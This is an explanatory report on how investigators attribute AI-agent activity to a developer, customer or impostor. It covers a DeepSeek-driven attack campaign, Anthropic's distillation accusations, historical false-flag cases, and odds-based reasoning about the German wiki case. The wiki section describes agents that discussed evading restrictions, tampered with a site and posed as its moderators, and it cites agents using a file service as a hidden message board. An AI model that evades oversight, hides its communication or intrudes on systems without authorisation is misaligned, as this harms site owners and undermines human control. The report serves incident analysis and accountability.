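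The agent used a DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. People can download DeepSeek's models, but this operator connected to DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek should have received the prompts and could have kept them. An agent that uses a downloadable Chinese model may therefore still be traceable, but a victim abroad would have had difficulty getting DeepSeek to search its records.

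DeepSeek's was not the only model on the machine. The operator had also set up three coding tools:

- **Claude Code**, through a third-party relay. Its history had only ten entries over three sessions, nearly all of them checks that the connection worked.
- **Codex**, OpenAI's coding tool, with GPT-5.4 through the same relay. The operator had given it full access to folders of attack code, but its chat logs were missing.
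- **Qwen Code**, through an Alibaba service that offered models from several Chinese developers. The operator had used it in two sessions.

An investigator with only the Codex folder might have blamed an OpenAI model for the attacks, while one with only the session logs would have blamed DeepSeek's. Unit 42 had both and still could not determine whether Codex had helped, though it found a "notable" correlation between the folders open to Codex and the campaigns that succeeded. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a summary by the University of Texas security centre UT Austin RSOC, reports that the operator used neither Claude Code nor Codex for attacks. The evidence supports this for Claude Code but not for Codex.

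OpenAI is better placed to answer the question. The operator had limited the storage of responses, which explains the missing chats. Unit 42 notes that this did not affect the logs in OpenAI's safety systems. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it "believes" is connected to the campaign. That caution is understandable because the operator reached OpenAI through a relay.

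The files also show how easily the model could be given too much credit. In a session on 7 May 2026, apparently after a single instruction, the agent chose which software to attack, looked for exposed computers and made two attempts to break in, both of which failed. The same operator, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. A person using ordinary scripts had attacked the confirmed victims, but reports of an autonomous DeepSeek campaign could have led them to conclude that a model had done it.

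Unit 42 places the operator in the Chinese city of Zhuhai. It cites the operator's GitHub activity, including a tool that collects news of software flaws, but doesn't explain how this led to the city. The language and the choice of models would fit millions of people. Unit 42 does not claim that the operator worked for the state, and the agent's indiscriminate attacks on computers inside China make that less likely. The manual attack on a government body in Malaysia was more persistent, though Unit 42 regards the operator's wider activity as opportunistic.

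### Rival companies

Anthropic's February 2026 accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude through false accounts is the most detailed public example of a developer attributing such activity to named competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives separate figures and grounds for each:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Grounds that Anthropic gives |
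|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted its public product plans |

The exchanges came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, and it reports that the companies got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the rivals' requests with those of unrelated customers.

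Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic are good signs that one party controlled a group of accounts, but because of that mixing, the party could be the reseller. To identify the reseller's customer, Anthropic needed something the customer had left in the requests themselves, and the metadata seems to have provided it. Anthropic doesn't disclose what the metadata contained, but a request from a programming tool might, for example, include a user name or the name of an internal project.

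The timing of MiniMax's traffic is supporting evidence at best. Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could later compare the dates of the traffic with the release. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A company collecting training data would switch that quickly, but many ordinary customers also move quickly to a better model.

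Volume also needs careful interpretation, especially for DeepSeek. Fifty programmers who each had 100 exchanges a day with a coding agent would reach 150,000 in a month without training anything on the answers. The content of the requests is a better sign of distillation. Some requests were for Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and others were for it to write out the reasoning behind an existing answer. Both are more useful for training a model than for finishing a programming job. The content suggests why someone sent the requests, but Anthropic bases its view of who sent them mainly on the metadata.

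Anthropic expresses "high confidence" in all three attributions and says that industry partners had, in some cases, seen the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the metadata or the partners' evidence. It also competes with the three companies and uses the same post to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. The accusation may still be true, but these interests are reasons to want confirmation from someone else.

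TechInformed reported that none of the three accused companies had responded publicly, or to journalists' questions, when it published its article. Their silence is poor evidence either way, since a company may have legal reasons not to comment. In a September advisory, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation from American models, including Claude and GPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Intelligence agencies can draw on sources that Anthropic lacks. The advisory is strong support to the extent that the agencies used such sources, and weaker support if they relied mainly on what the American developers had told them.

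Distillation also makes it harder to tell whose model an agent is running on. If a site owner finds an agent that calls itself Claude and writes much as Claude does, a rival could have been running the real Claude through a false account, perhaps while collecting examples of how it uses a computer, which Anthropic lists among Moonshot's aims. The rival could also have been running its own model, trained on Claude's outputs. Only in the first case should there be a transcript of Claude ordering the actions in the site's log. Anthropic reports that the false accounts were spread across outside cloud platforms as well as its own API, so if it found no match in its records, the site owner would still need to ask the cloud companies that sell Claude.

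## False flags and wrong trails in earlier security incidents

Outsiders can't yet test Anthropic's accusations against its rivals, because most of the evidence is private. Older incidents are better for testing methods of attribution, since anyone can compare the first conclusion with evidence that emerged later. The intruders in the five cases below were people. Two cases involved a false flag, which is evidence planted to make activity look like someone else's. In the other three, nobody is known to have forged anything, but officials, experts or critics drew wrong conclusions from genuine traces.

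### Solar Sunrise (1998)

In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified computers at American military bases. By 25 February the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised systems, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2023). Investigators traced the connections and found that the intruders had used Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq.

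The timing made it easy to believe that Iraq was behind the attack. Iraq had declared three sites off-limits to weapons inspectors in January, and the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf. The intruders had entered logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military needed in order to deploy. John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, called the attack the "most organized and systematic" the Pentagon had seen.

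The break-in itself didn't take a government's resources. The Register notes that it exploited a well-known flaw for which a patch had been available for months. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a "red team" that attacks American systems to test them. According to BRG's *Nervous System*, a hacker on that team had planned a similar attack for a possible exercise and thought the real one almost pointless by comparison.

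Accounts differ on how firmly officials believed the Iraqi explanation. The Register reports that Hamre and others became convinced of it. In DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, Hamre recalls that after about a week they thought it was "probably hackers", but an "overseas element" left them unsure. He said this after the arrests, when earlier doubts were easier to recall.

The intruders had passed through several machines, so investigators needed logs from the machines' owners. Harvard University handed over records on 13 February. The owner of another computer agreed to turn off a setting that trimmed its log files. After about three weeks, investigators identified two 16-year-olds in Cloverdale, California, and Ehud Tenenbaum, an older Israeli teenager who had guided them. The intruders really had connected through Emirnet, but only as a relay.

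### Sony Pictures (2014)

On 24 November 2014, employees of Sony Pictures logged in and saw a window with the words "Hacked By #GOP", short for Guardians of Peace. The attackers disabled thousands of computers and published stolen films and documents. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. That summer, North Korea had threatened a "merciless response" to the film.

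The FBI took 25 days to blame the North Korean government. The FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation* gave three grounds:

- The malware resembled earlier North Korean malware in particular lines of code, encryption and methods of deleting data.
- IP addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses written into the malware.
- The tools were similar to those in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and media, which the FBI also attributed to North Korea.

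Many security experts were not convinced that North Korea had hacked Sony. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014), analysts said that hackers could easily buy software of the kind that wiped Sony's computers. Marc Rogers, a researcher at Cloudflare, objected that the addresses in the malware belonged to public proxies, which are relays open to anyone. Slate's *Sony hacks and North Korea* (2015) accepted this but pointed out that the FBI had actually claimed that North Korean addresses had been in contact with those relays. This would be much better evidence, but the FBI hadn't published the records behind it.

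The motive was also in doubt. The attackers' first email, on 21 November, demanded money and did not mention the film. They did not publicly demand its withdrawal until 8 December, after North Korea had publicly denied involvement. In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, Schneier suggested that the people who stole the data might not be the people making threats over the film. The company Taia Global looked for traces of the attackers' native language in their English. Its preliminary result, which Schneier quoted in *More Data on Attributing the Sony Attack*, was that they were most likely Russian.

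In January the FBI's director, Comey (2015), added in *Addressing the Cyber Security Threat* that the Guardians of Peace nearly always used relays, but several times "got sloppy" and connected directly, from addresses that only North Koreans used. He also said that FBI analysts had compared the group's writings with those from earlier North Korean attacks and recognised the same people. Rogers (2015), in *Response to the latest Sony comments by FBI Director Comey*, asked which attacks those were, a fair question because outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

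The public saw much more of the evidence on 6 September 2018, when the Justice Department unsealed a complaint against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. The Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department announces charges against North Korean in 2014 Sony hack* (2018) called the 172-page document unusually detailed. Shields (2018), in *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI agent's sworn statement, draws on about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts. The accounts connect the attack to Park in several steps:

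1. In September 2014 a Facebook account called "Andoson David" posted a link to malware on the pages of two actors in *The Interview*. The malware was on a legitimate company's web server that the intruders had taken over.
2. On 5 December the same server sent an email with a link to stolen Sony data, so whoever had targeted the actors very probably had a part in the theft.
3. On seven days in September, one device opened both "Andoson David" and a second Facebook account, "John Mogabe". In December someone used a North Korean address to open the email account behind "John Mogabe". The same address had scanned a Sony web server on 22 September.
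4. The email account behind "Andoson David" had an encrypted file in its online storage. Only one other account had permission to open it, and Park used that account for work at Chosun Expo, which Shields describes as a front company for the North Korean government.

These records are evidence against some of the sceptics' best arguments. The attackers were researching the film's actors in early September, so their interest in the film did not come from newspaper coverage in December. Outsiders are also unlikely to have merely hijacked a North Korean computer. The activity came from four addresses for about two years, then moved in March 2016 to four others, each higher than the address it replaced by the same number. People used some of these addresses for their personal accounts as well as for attacks.

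Shields counts two blocks of addresses as North Korean. A company in Pyongyang holds one, which has 1,024 addresses. The other has 256 addresses and is registered to a company in China, though North Korea has leased or used it since before 2010. An investigator who relied on the public register would have put those 256 addresses in the wrong country.

The complaint, which came nearly four years after the attack, supports the FBI's first conclusion. But it had to show only probable cause, and no court has tested it at trial. Shields also acknowledges that several people may have shared some of the accounts, so the evidence that North Korea was responsible is stronger than the evidence of what Park did personally.

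### TV5Monde (2015)

On the evening of 8 April 2015, a cyberattack took the French broadcaster TV5Monde's television channels off the air. Messages on its website and social media pages claimed the attack for the "CyberCaliphate" and threatened France in the name of Islamic State.

The claim that Islamic State was behind the TV5Monde attack was plausible. Islamist gunmen had attacked the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris three months earlier. According to BuzzFeed News' *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS To Hack French TV*, a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate had taken over social media accounts of the US military's Central Command in January, and Islamic State had posted a video praising the group hours before the TV5Monde attack. But France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advised the broadcaster's director to say only that the messages claimed to come from Islamic State,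 according to the BBC's *How France's TV5 was almost destroyed by 'Russian hackers'*.

DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015) reported that by 10 June French investigators were looking instead at a Russian group, which the security company FireEye calls APT28. FireEye told BuzzFeed News that the CyberCaliphate's website was in the same address block as known APT28 machines. That alone would be weak evidence, but FireEye said the website also used a server and a domain registrar that APT28 had used before.

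Experts who agreed that APT28 had been inside the network could still disagree about who was behind the sabotage. Writing for the security company Trend Micro, Ferguson (2015) gave three possible explanations in *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate*: two unrelated intruders might have attacked the same broadcaster, APT28 might have passed information to Islamists, or APT28 might have staged the whole attack. Ferguson leaned towards two unrelated intruders, because such a public attack would have been out of character for APT28 and a French broadcaster was an obvious target for both groups.

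The broadcaster's own logs made that explanation less plausible. *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (Suiche, 2017) summarises a talk in which ANSSI described its investigation. ANSSI collected about 300 gigabytes of compressed logs and 13 terabytes of copied disks and memory, and from these it reconstructed a single intrusion that began on 23 January. The attacker created an administrator account on 11 February, spent weeks collecting and checking passwords, took over the social media accounts, and then ran the commands that disabled the network equipment. The jihadist messages and the blank screens were therefore probably the work of one intruder.

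The attacker had also left a copy of njRAT, a remote-control program popular with hackers in the Middle East, but never ran it. Suiche calls it a decoy, though ANSSI wasn't sure why it was there. If it was meant to support the Islamist story, leaving it unused was a mistake, because logs can show whether a program has run.

Official attribution took far longer. In 2016 TV5Monde's director told the BBC that investigators would probably never learn why the hackers chose the broadcaster or who had ordered the attack. In October 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed "CyberCaliphate" among the names associated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but did not include TV5Monde among the attacks it blamed on the GRU. France named the GRU on 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack, in its Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to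 the Russian military intelligence service*, which gave no evidence about TV5Monde.

### Olympic Destroyer (2018)

Malware disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. It took down the Games' website and wireless network, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Security companies called it Olympic Destroyer, and within days they had found that its code resembled code used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

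The best match was with Lazarus, the North Korean group that Shields later linked to the Sony attack. Microsoft's tools for building Windows programs add a small block of data called the Rich header to each program. It records which versions of the tools were used. Few people know it is there, and unrelated programs seldom have the same one. Kaspersky found that the header in one of Olympic Destroyer's components was identical to the one in an older Lazarus program and matched nothing else in its collection. North Korea was also an obvious suspect for an attack on South Korea, although Kim Jong Un had sent his sister to the ceremony.

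Kaspersky's staff then visited an affected site in South Korea, where the attackers' methods did not look like Lazarus's, so they re-examined the header. According to the header, the programmer had used Microsoft tools from the late 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out, and the rest of its code fitted a 2010 version of the tools. Someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Kaspersky announced this on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

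The mismatch exposed the forgery but did not show who was responsible for it. In late February *The Washington Post* had quoted unnamed American officials who blamed the GRU and said it had also used North Korean IP addresses. The United States publicly accused the GRU on 19 October 2020, when it unsealed an indictment of six GRU officers for a series of attacks that included this one. The British government said the same day that the GRU had tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Russia also had a motive, since the Olympic authorities had barred its team over doping and let its athletes compete only as neutrals.

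### Turla (2019)

Turla is a spying group that researchers widely associate with Russia. In November 2017 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described Neuron and Nautilus, two programs that Turla used. Readers would naturally have assumed that Turla had written them.

In some of the same operations, though, the traces pointed to Iran. Victims' computers, many of them in the Middle East, contained Iranian spying tools and received commands from servers that an Iranian group had set up. A defender who looked up those servers and recognised the tools would have had good reason to blame Iran. The victims' location would have strengthened that conclusion, because Iranian groups often spy on neighbouring countries.

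The British centre and the American NSA corrected both readings in a joint advisory on 21 October 2019. Neuron and Nautilus were very likely Iranian in origin, and Turla had been using both the tools and the Iranian group's access to its victims. Turla had connected from its own machines to the panels the Iranians used to control infected computers, and had made some of those computers download Turla's tools. It had also copied files from the Iranian servers, including records of what the Iranian operators typed. The agencies judged that the Iranians were almost certainly unaware of this.

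The correction came 23 months after the first British description. The security company Symantec had reported one such takeover in June 2019, but the agencies could describe the whole arrangement. They published little about how they had observed the connections between Turla's machines and the Iranian panels, so outsiders have to take those connections largely on trust.

### Planted evidence and borrowed infrastructure

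Closer study showed that the copied header in Olympic Destroyer had been planted. A forger has to make a planted clue consistent with all the other evidence, so investigators can look for inconsistencies.

Turla borrowed servers that really did belong to the Iranian group. The victims' computers had contacted those servers, so a closer look at the traces would only have confirmed the link to Iran. The mistake was to assume that whoever set up a server was the one using it. To correct it, an investigator needed to see who besides the victims was connecting to the servers. Officials made the same mistake with Emirnet in 1998, although the teenagers were probably trying to hide their location, not to implicate Iraq.

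With AI agents, the use of someone else's infrastructure is a more common problem than forged evidence. For example, strangers can request page visits through ChatGPT or run agents on stolen API keys. The traces this leaves are authentic, so checking their authenticity won't show who directed the activity.

### What the forgers left alone

In both false flags, the attackers forged evidence that took little work to fake. Posting a slogan under the name CyberCaliphate takes minutes. Anyone who knew about the Rich header could copy it, much as the scanners that posed as AI crawlers copied ClaudeBot's user agent. The header had seemed trustworthy because it was obscure. An investigator should ask how much work it would take to fake a piece of evidence, rather than how few people would think of faking it.

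Nobody in these cases forged the evidence that was hardest to fake. To fake the records in the Sony complaint, an impostor would have had to operate from North Korean IP addresses before the attack, connect the right accounts on the right devices, and carry on for years afterwards. Faking the TV5Monde logs would have required a second intruder to alter records across a network that someone else was also using.

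These five cases may make forgers look clumsier than they are, because people can learn only from forgeries that someone detected. Any incident in which a false flag fully succeeded is still attributed to the wrong party.

In the Olympic case, one inconsistency outweighed an exact match and many looser ones only because it meant the header could not be genuine, since tools from the 1990s could not have produced that program. Taia Global's finding about Sony was also inconsistent with the North Korean explanation, but it carried much less weight because Korean speakers can make mistakes that look Russian and a short set of threats gives little text to judge by. *Did the DPRK Hack Sony? (2014)* also called the malware's language setting "completely useless" as evidence and gave more weight to reused code and infrastructure, though Olympic Destroyer later showed that reused code needs checking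 too.

Private records settled most of the cases. The Solar Sunrise investigation required logs from the owners of the intermediate machines, the Sony investigation required warrants for email accounts, and the Turla investigation required information held by intelligence agencies. Public analysis was much better at ruling out explanations than at proving them. Kaspersky could show from the malware itself that the header was false, but it took a government to name the officers behind it.

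### Lessons for AI agents

The lesson about private records also applies to agents, except that an AI developer may well have a stake in who is guilty, which Harvard and the email providers did not.

How hard evidence is to fake still matters, but agents make some kinds easier to fake. Months of consistent activity on dozens of accounts used to require a staff, and an operator could now have agents produce it. Anyone who can buy access to a model can now easily copy its style. It remains hard to sign with a developer's private key, send traffic from an IP address block that the developer controls, or insert an entry in a cloud provider's records. A distinctive phrase is also hard to fake before the case becomes public, but copycats can use it the day after.

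Two incompatible identities in an intruder's messages are weaker evidence of deception when the intruder is an AI agent than when it is a human, because agents contradict themselves without intending to deceive, as Grok did on the decoy servers. A contradiction in data that the model didn't write, such as a signature dated before the developer created the signing key, is better evidence of forgery.

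Investigators will also get less help from personal slips when an agent carries out the attack. The people in the Sony case read their own email from the same IP addresses they used for the attack. An agent can't make that kind of slip, though its operator still can.

Motive was a poor guide to who was responsible in several of these cases, and is likely to be a worse one with agents. Officials in 1998 may at least have been right that Iraq wanted to disrupt the deployment, but an agent may attack a target by mistake, as in Irregular's tests.

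## Weighing the clues together: the German wiki case

In the German wiki case, outsiders published nearly all their evidence on 4 September 2026, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that the agents were its own. Anyone can therefore weigh the evidence as it stood on 4 September and check their conclusion against OpenAI's confirmation.

### What the researchers found

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They published their findings on collusion.wiki with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. None of the four could see OpenAI's records, so they worked from the German wiki's edit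 histories and public server logs.

They first had to show that the editors were agents. The edits came faster than people could have made them, and the editors called themselves and each other agents. The content also looked like a test, with the agents answering timed series of questions, usually five per series. In one series that collusion.wiki reconstructs, they believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then a wait of 43 minutes and 30 seconds, and then far less time for each later question. They kept notes on pages with names like "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5". This is very good evidence that software was taking a test, but it doesn't identify the developer, because many organisations test AI models.

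For the question of who ran the agents, the main findings were these:

| Clue | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Source of the edits | 98.5% of about 17,000 edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft Azure |
| Other routes | 197 edits came through Amazon's cloud, DigitalOcean or Tor |
| Page reads | 380,901 requests in June came from addresses on OpenAI's ChatGPT-User list |
| Names | The agents used over 3,700 names, about half of which hinted at OpenAI |
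| Visits | Addresses in blocks registered to OpenAI visited from 21 June |
| Stop | The agents stopped editing on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July |
| Behaviour | Some posts dealt with evading restrictions, tampering with the wiki or posing as its moderators |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains why reports give different totals for the number of posts. About 17,000 of the roughly 18,000 posts were on DSEWiki, and the rest were on other sites, including PublicTestWiki, Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org.

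### How probable each clue is under the three explanations

The activity could have come from an internal run by the developer, a customer (here including contractors and thieves with stolen accounts) or an impostor (including rival companies). Nearly all of the clues fit an internal run, so an investigator also has to ask how likely each clue would be if a customer or an impostor were responsible.

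The edits from Azure addresses are moderate evidence of an internal OpenAI run. OpenAI relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so an internal run would very probably produce mostly Azure addresses. A customer might also use Azure, but could just as well use Amazon's cloud, Google's, or an office computer. An impostor would have the same options, but would have some reason to prefer Azure if the aim was to implicate OpenAI.

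The 197 edits from elsewhere, just over 1% of the total, barely affect the comparison. The agents discussed Tor in their messages, so they may well have chosen these routes themselves, as any operator's agents could have. A careful forger who wanted to implicate OpenAI would probably have avoided Amazon, but one who left thousands of agents unattended might not have noticed them using it.

The 380,901 requests from ChatGPT-User addresses come to nearly 13,000 a day, or about nine a minute, on a site that people had almost stopped using. That is too many to have come from members of the public asking ChatGPT about an old German programming wiki. The agents were almost certainly reading the pages through OpenAI's page-fetching service.

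That is strong evidence against an impostor, who would have had to get ChatGPT to open pages hundreds of thousands of times. It does little to distinguish an internal run from a customer's use. OpenAI describes ChatGPT-User as a service for requests that users make, which on its own would make a customer the more natural explanation. But a developer also has good reason to test a model with a product's tools if it wants to know how the model will perform in that product.

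Account names like "OAIResearchMar26" would be unsurprising under any of the explanations. Other companies' models often mistakenly give OpenAI's name, and, as TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* points out, anyone can name an account after a lab.

The visits, and the fact that the agents stopped a day after the first one, look like the most damaging evidence. According to SiliconANGLE, the visits came from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, and the visitors browsed the way a person would. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the researchers interpret this as OpenAI employees having learned of the activity and shut the agents down.

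Only a visit before the agents stopped can help explain why they did. Seetharaman and Satter describe repeated visits by OpenAI employees "after the episode", while collusion.wiki dates the first visit to the day before the agents stopped. Both descriptions can be largely right, because 30% of the activity that the researchers ascribe to individuals at OpenAI took place on 26 June, after the agents had gone quiet.

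A coincidence is possible but not very likely. The edits on DSEWiki ran for 40 days, from 24 May to 2 July. If an unrelated cause had ended the main burst of editing on a random one of those days, there would have been a 2 in 40 chance, or 5%, that it ended on the day of the first visit or the day after.

The logs would look the same, though, if a customer had been running the agents. OpenAI's staff might have noticed a strange pattern in the customer's account, opened the wiki to see what the agents were writing, and suspended the account the next day. The return in July fits either explanation, because a suspended customer can open another account and a developer can start another test. The visits and the stop are good evidence that OpenAI could switch the agents off, but it can do that to its customers' agents as well as its own.

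They are also weaker evidence against an impostor than they first appear. By 19 June the wiki's moderator was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. If the moderator had also complained to Microsoft and OpenAI, the complaint could have led OpenAI's staff to visit the wiki and Microsoft to shut down an impostor's machines. This explanation is less probable than the researchers' interpretation because it requires a complaint that nobody has reported, but it does not require much coincidence.

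The agents' behaviour is the clue that best distinguishes an internal run from a customer's use. The researchers argue that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have blocked some of what the agents did. Developers train their commercial models to refuse certain requests and run software that checks prompts and outputs for misuse. These protections may be weaker or absent in an internal test, because the developer may want to see what the model does without them or may not have added them yet. Agents that discussed evading restrictions and tampering with a website are therefore more likely to have been in a test than in a product.

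This argument is open to several objections. Safeguards can fail, as they did when the group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Many are also designed to catch people with harmful aims. If a customer had asked an agent for the average wage of a cashier, a filter that examined only the request would have found nothing wrong, and the agent's later behaviour might have escaped notice. Some customers also work under looser terms. Microsoft, for example, has let certain Azure customers turn off abuse monitoring.

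The number of posts weakens these objections. If a filter had an independent chance of catching each post, even one that flagged only one in a thousand would have flagged about 17 of the 17,000, which should have been enough for someone to look at the account. But the agents copied each other's wording, so a filter that missed a phrase once would probably have missed it every time. The argument from safeguards is reasonable, but outsiders have no figures for how often OpenAI's safeguards fail against this kind of behaviour.

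### The odds rule

Investigators can combine clues with a rule from probability theory:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratios

The prior odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of another, before the investigator considers the clues. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the clues are considered. Each clue contributes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that clue if the first explanation is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true.

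The figures below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and another investigator might reasonably choose others.

| | Internal run | Customer | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all edits come from Azure | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Agents read through ChatGPT-User | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Agents do things that safeguards should block | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The figures in a row don't have to add up to 1, because they are the probabilities of one clue in three different situations. If an internal run and a customer are equally probable at the start, the odds between them are 1 to 1. The calculation then goes as follows:

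1. The Azure edits have a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 2.25, so the odds become 2.25 to 1 in favour of an internal run.
2. The page reads have a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, which raises the odds to 2.7 to 1.
3. The behaviour has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, which raises them to 13.5 to 1.

The same steps give odds of 90 to 1 in favor of an internal run over an impostor. The investigator turns the odds into percentages by dividing each product in the table by the sum of all three, 0.293. The result is about 92% for an internal run, 7% for a customer and 1% for an impostor.

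Equal priors probably understate the chance of a customer. OpenAI has far more customers than test runs, so someone who sees an OpenAI model at work on a random website should normally expect a customer. Suppose a customer is ten times as probable at the start as either of the other explanations. The probabilities given the same clues are then about 57% for an internal run, 42% for a customer and 1% for an impostor. An internal run is still the best explanation, but an investigator who acted on it would have about a 43% chance of being wrong.

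There were also reasons to give an internal run a higher starting probability. Few customers run thousands of agents through a timed quiz. By the end of August, OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face incident, in which, as Nolan describes it, agents in an internal evaluation had used a company file-sharing service as a message board. An investigator who therefore started by thinking an internal run three times as probable as either alternative would end up with a 97% probability for an internal run. That investigator could not then count the resemblance to the Hugging Face agents as a further clue, because it would already be part of the prior.

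The result depends heavily on the argument from safeguards:

| Assumptions | Internal run | Customer | Impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priors, all three clues | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Equal priors, no safeguards clue | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Customer ten times likelier at the start, all three clues | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Customer ten times likelier at the start, no safeguards clue | 21% | 78% | Under 1% |

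In the last row, a customer becomes the best explanation by a wide margin. An investigator can also get a different answer while keeping the argument, by changing one estimate slightly. If a customer is ten times more likely at the start, the two main explanations become equally likely when the probability that a customer's agents would behave this way is 13.5% instead of 10%, and nobody outside OpenAI could have known which of those figures was more accurate.

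The estimate would also change if the "customer" were a contractor like Irregular, with access to a model that had few safeguards. If the probability of the behaviour is 0.4 for such an operator, then starting from equal priors, the probability is 76% for an internal run and 23% for the contractor.

In every row, however, an internal run and a customer together account for about 99% of the probability. The evidence that the agents used OpenAI's models or services was therefore far stronger than the evidence that OpenAI itself had started them.

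The rule also assumes that exactly one of the explanations is true. If OpenAI ran the main swarm and someone else was behind the 197 edits or the return in July, a single calculation for the whole case would not show that. The investigator would have to work out the odds separately for each group of edits, with less evidence for the smaller groups.

### Clues that depend on each other

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent under each explanation. If an investigator assumes that a customer was responsible, for example, one clue must not make another more or less probable. Two log entries can come from the same source, just as two newspapers can print the same agency's report, and an investigator who counts them as separate evidence will be too confident.

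The Azure edits and the ChatGPT-User reads may have a common cause. The agents could have worked in an environment that OpenAI supplied and that ran on Microsoft's machines, with OpenAI's page-fetching service as one of its tools. If an investigator established that the edits came from such an environment, the reads would be expected no matter who had started the agents.

In principle, the investigator should replace each probability for the reads with the probability of the reads given both the explanation and the Azure edits. If those probabilities are the same under all three explanations, the reads add nothing and the investigator should leave them out. With equal priors, leaving them out gives about 82% for an internal run, 7% for a customer and 11% for an impostor.

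Without the reads, the odds between an internal run and a customer fall only slightly, from 13.5:1 to 11.25:1, because the reads did little to separate those two. But the probability of an impostor rises from 1% to 11%, because the reads were the clue an impostor would have found hardest to produce. Leaving them out altogether is probably too cautious, since anyone can rent an Azure machine, but doing so does not put its address on OpenAI's list for ChatGPT-User. The best estimate for the impostor is therefore somewhere between 1% and 11%.

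Dependence is a much bigger problem when an investigator counts every name or edit as a new clue. About 1,850 of the names hinted at OpenAI. If each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, multiplying them all would give a meaningless number with 77 digits. The agents read each other's messages and could copy each other's names, so the names are closer to one clue than to 1,850. If the first few dozen agents had named themselves after an unrelated company, thousands of others might have followed.

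Similarly, one decision about where to run the agents could explain all of the Azure edits, so 17,000 of them are not much better evidence than 1,000 would have been. If OpenAI found the agents and shut them down, that would explain both the visits and the stop, so those two clues are not independent either.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Many investigators don't trust themselves to put numbers on clues like these. Intelligence analysts often use a simpler procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, set out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Heuer worried that analysts tend to pick the explanation that seems most likely and then look for evidence that fits it. His procedure has them test every explanation against the same evidence.

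An analyst lists all the reasonable explanations and all the significant evidence, including evidence that one would expect to find but hasn't found. The analyst then makes a table with the explanations as columns, and works across it one clue at a time, marking whether the clue is consistent with each explanation. For the German wiki, the table might look like this:

| Clue | Internal run | Customer | Impostor |
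|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all edits from Azure | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| 197 edits by other routes | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Reads through ChatGPT-User | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Names that hint at OpenAI | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| OpenAI visits, then a stop | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Behaviour that safeguards should block | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

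A clue that is consistent with every explanation does not help to choose between them. Heuer compares such a clue to a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but not with which illness. The names and the Azure edits, which news reports mentioned most often, are clues of this kind.

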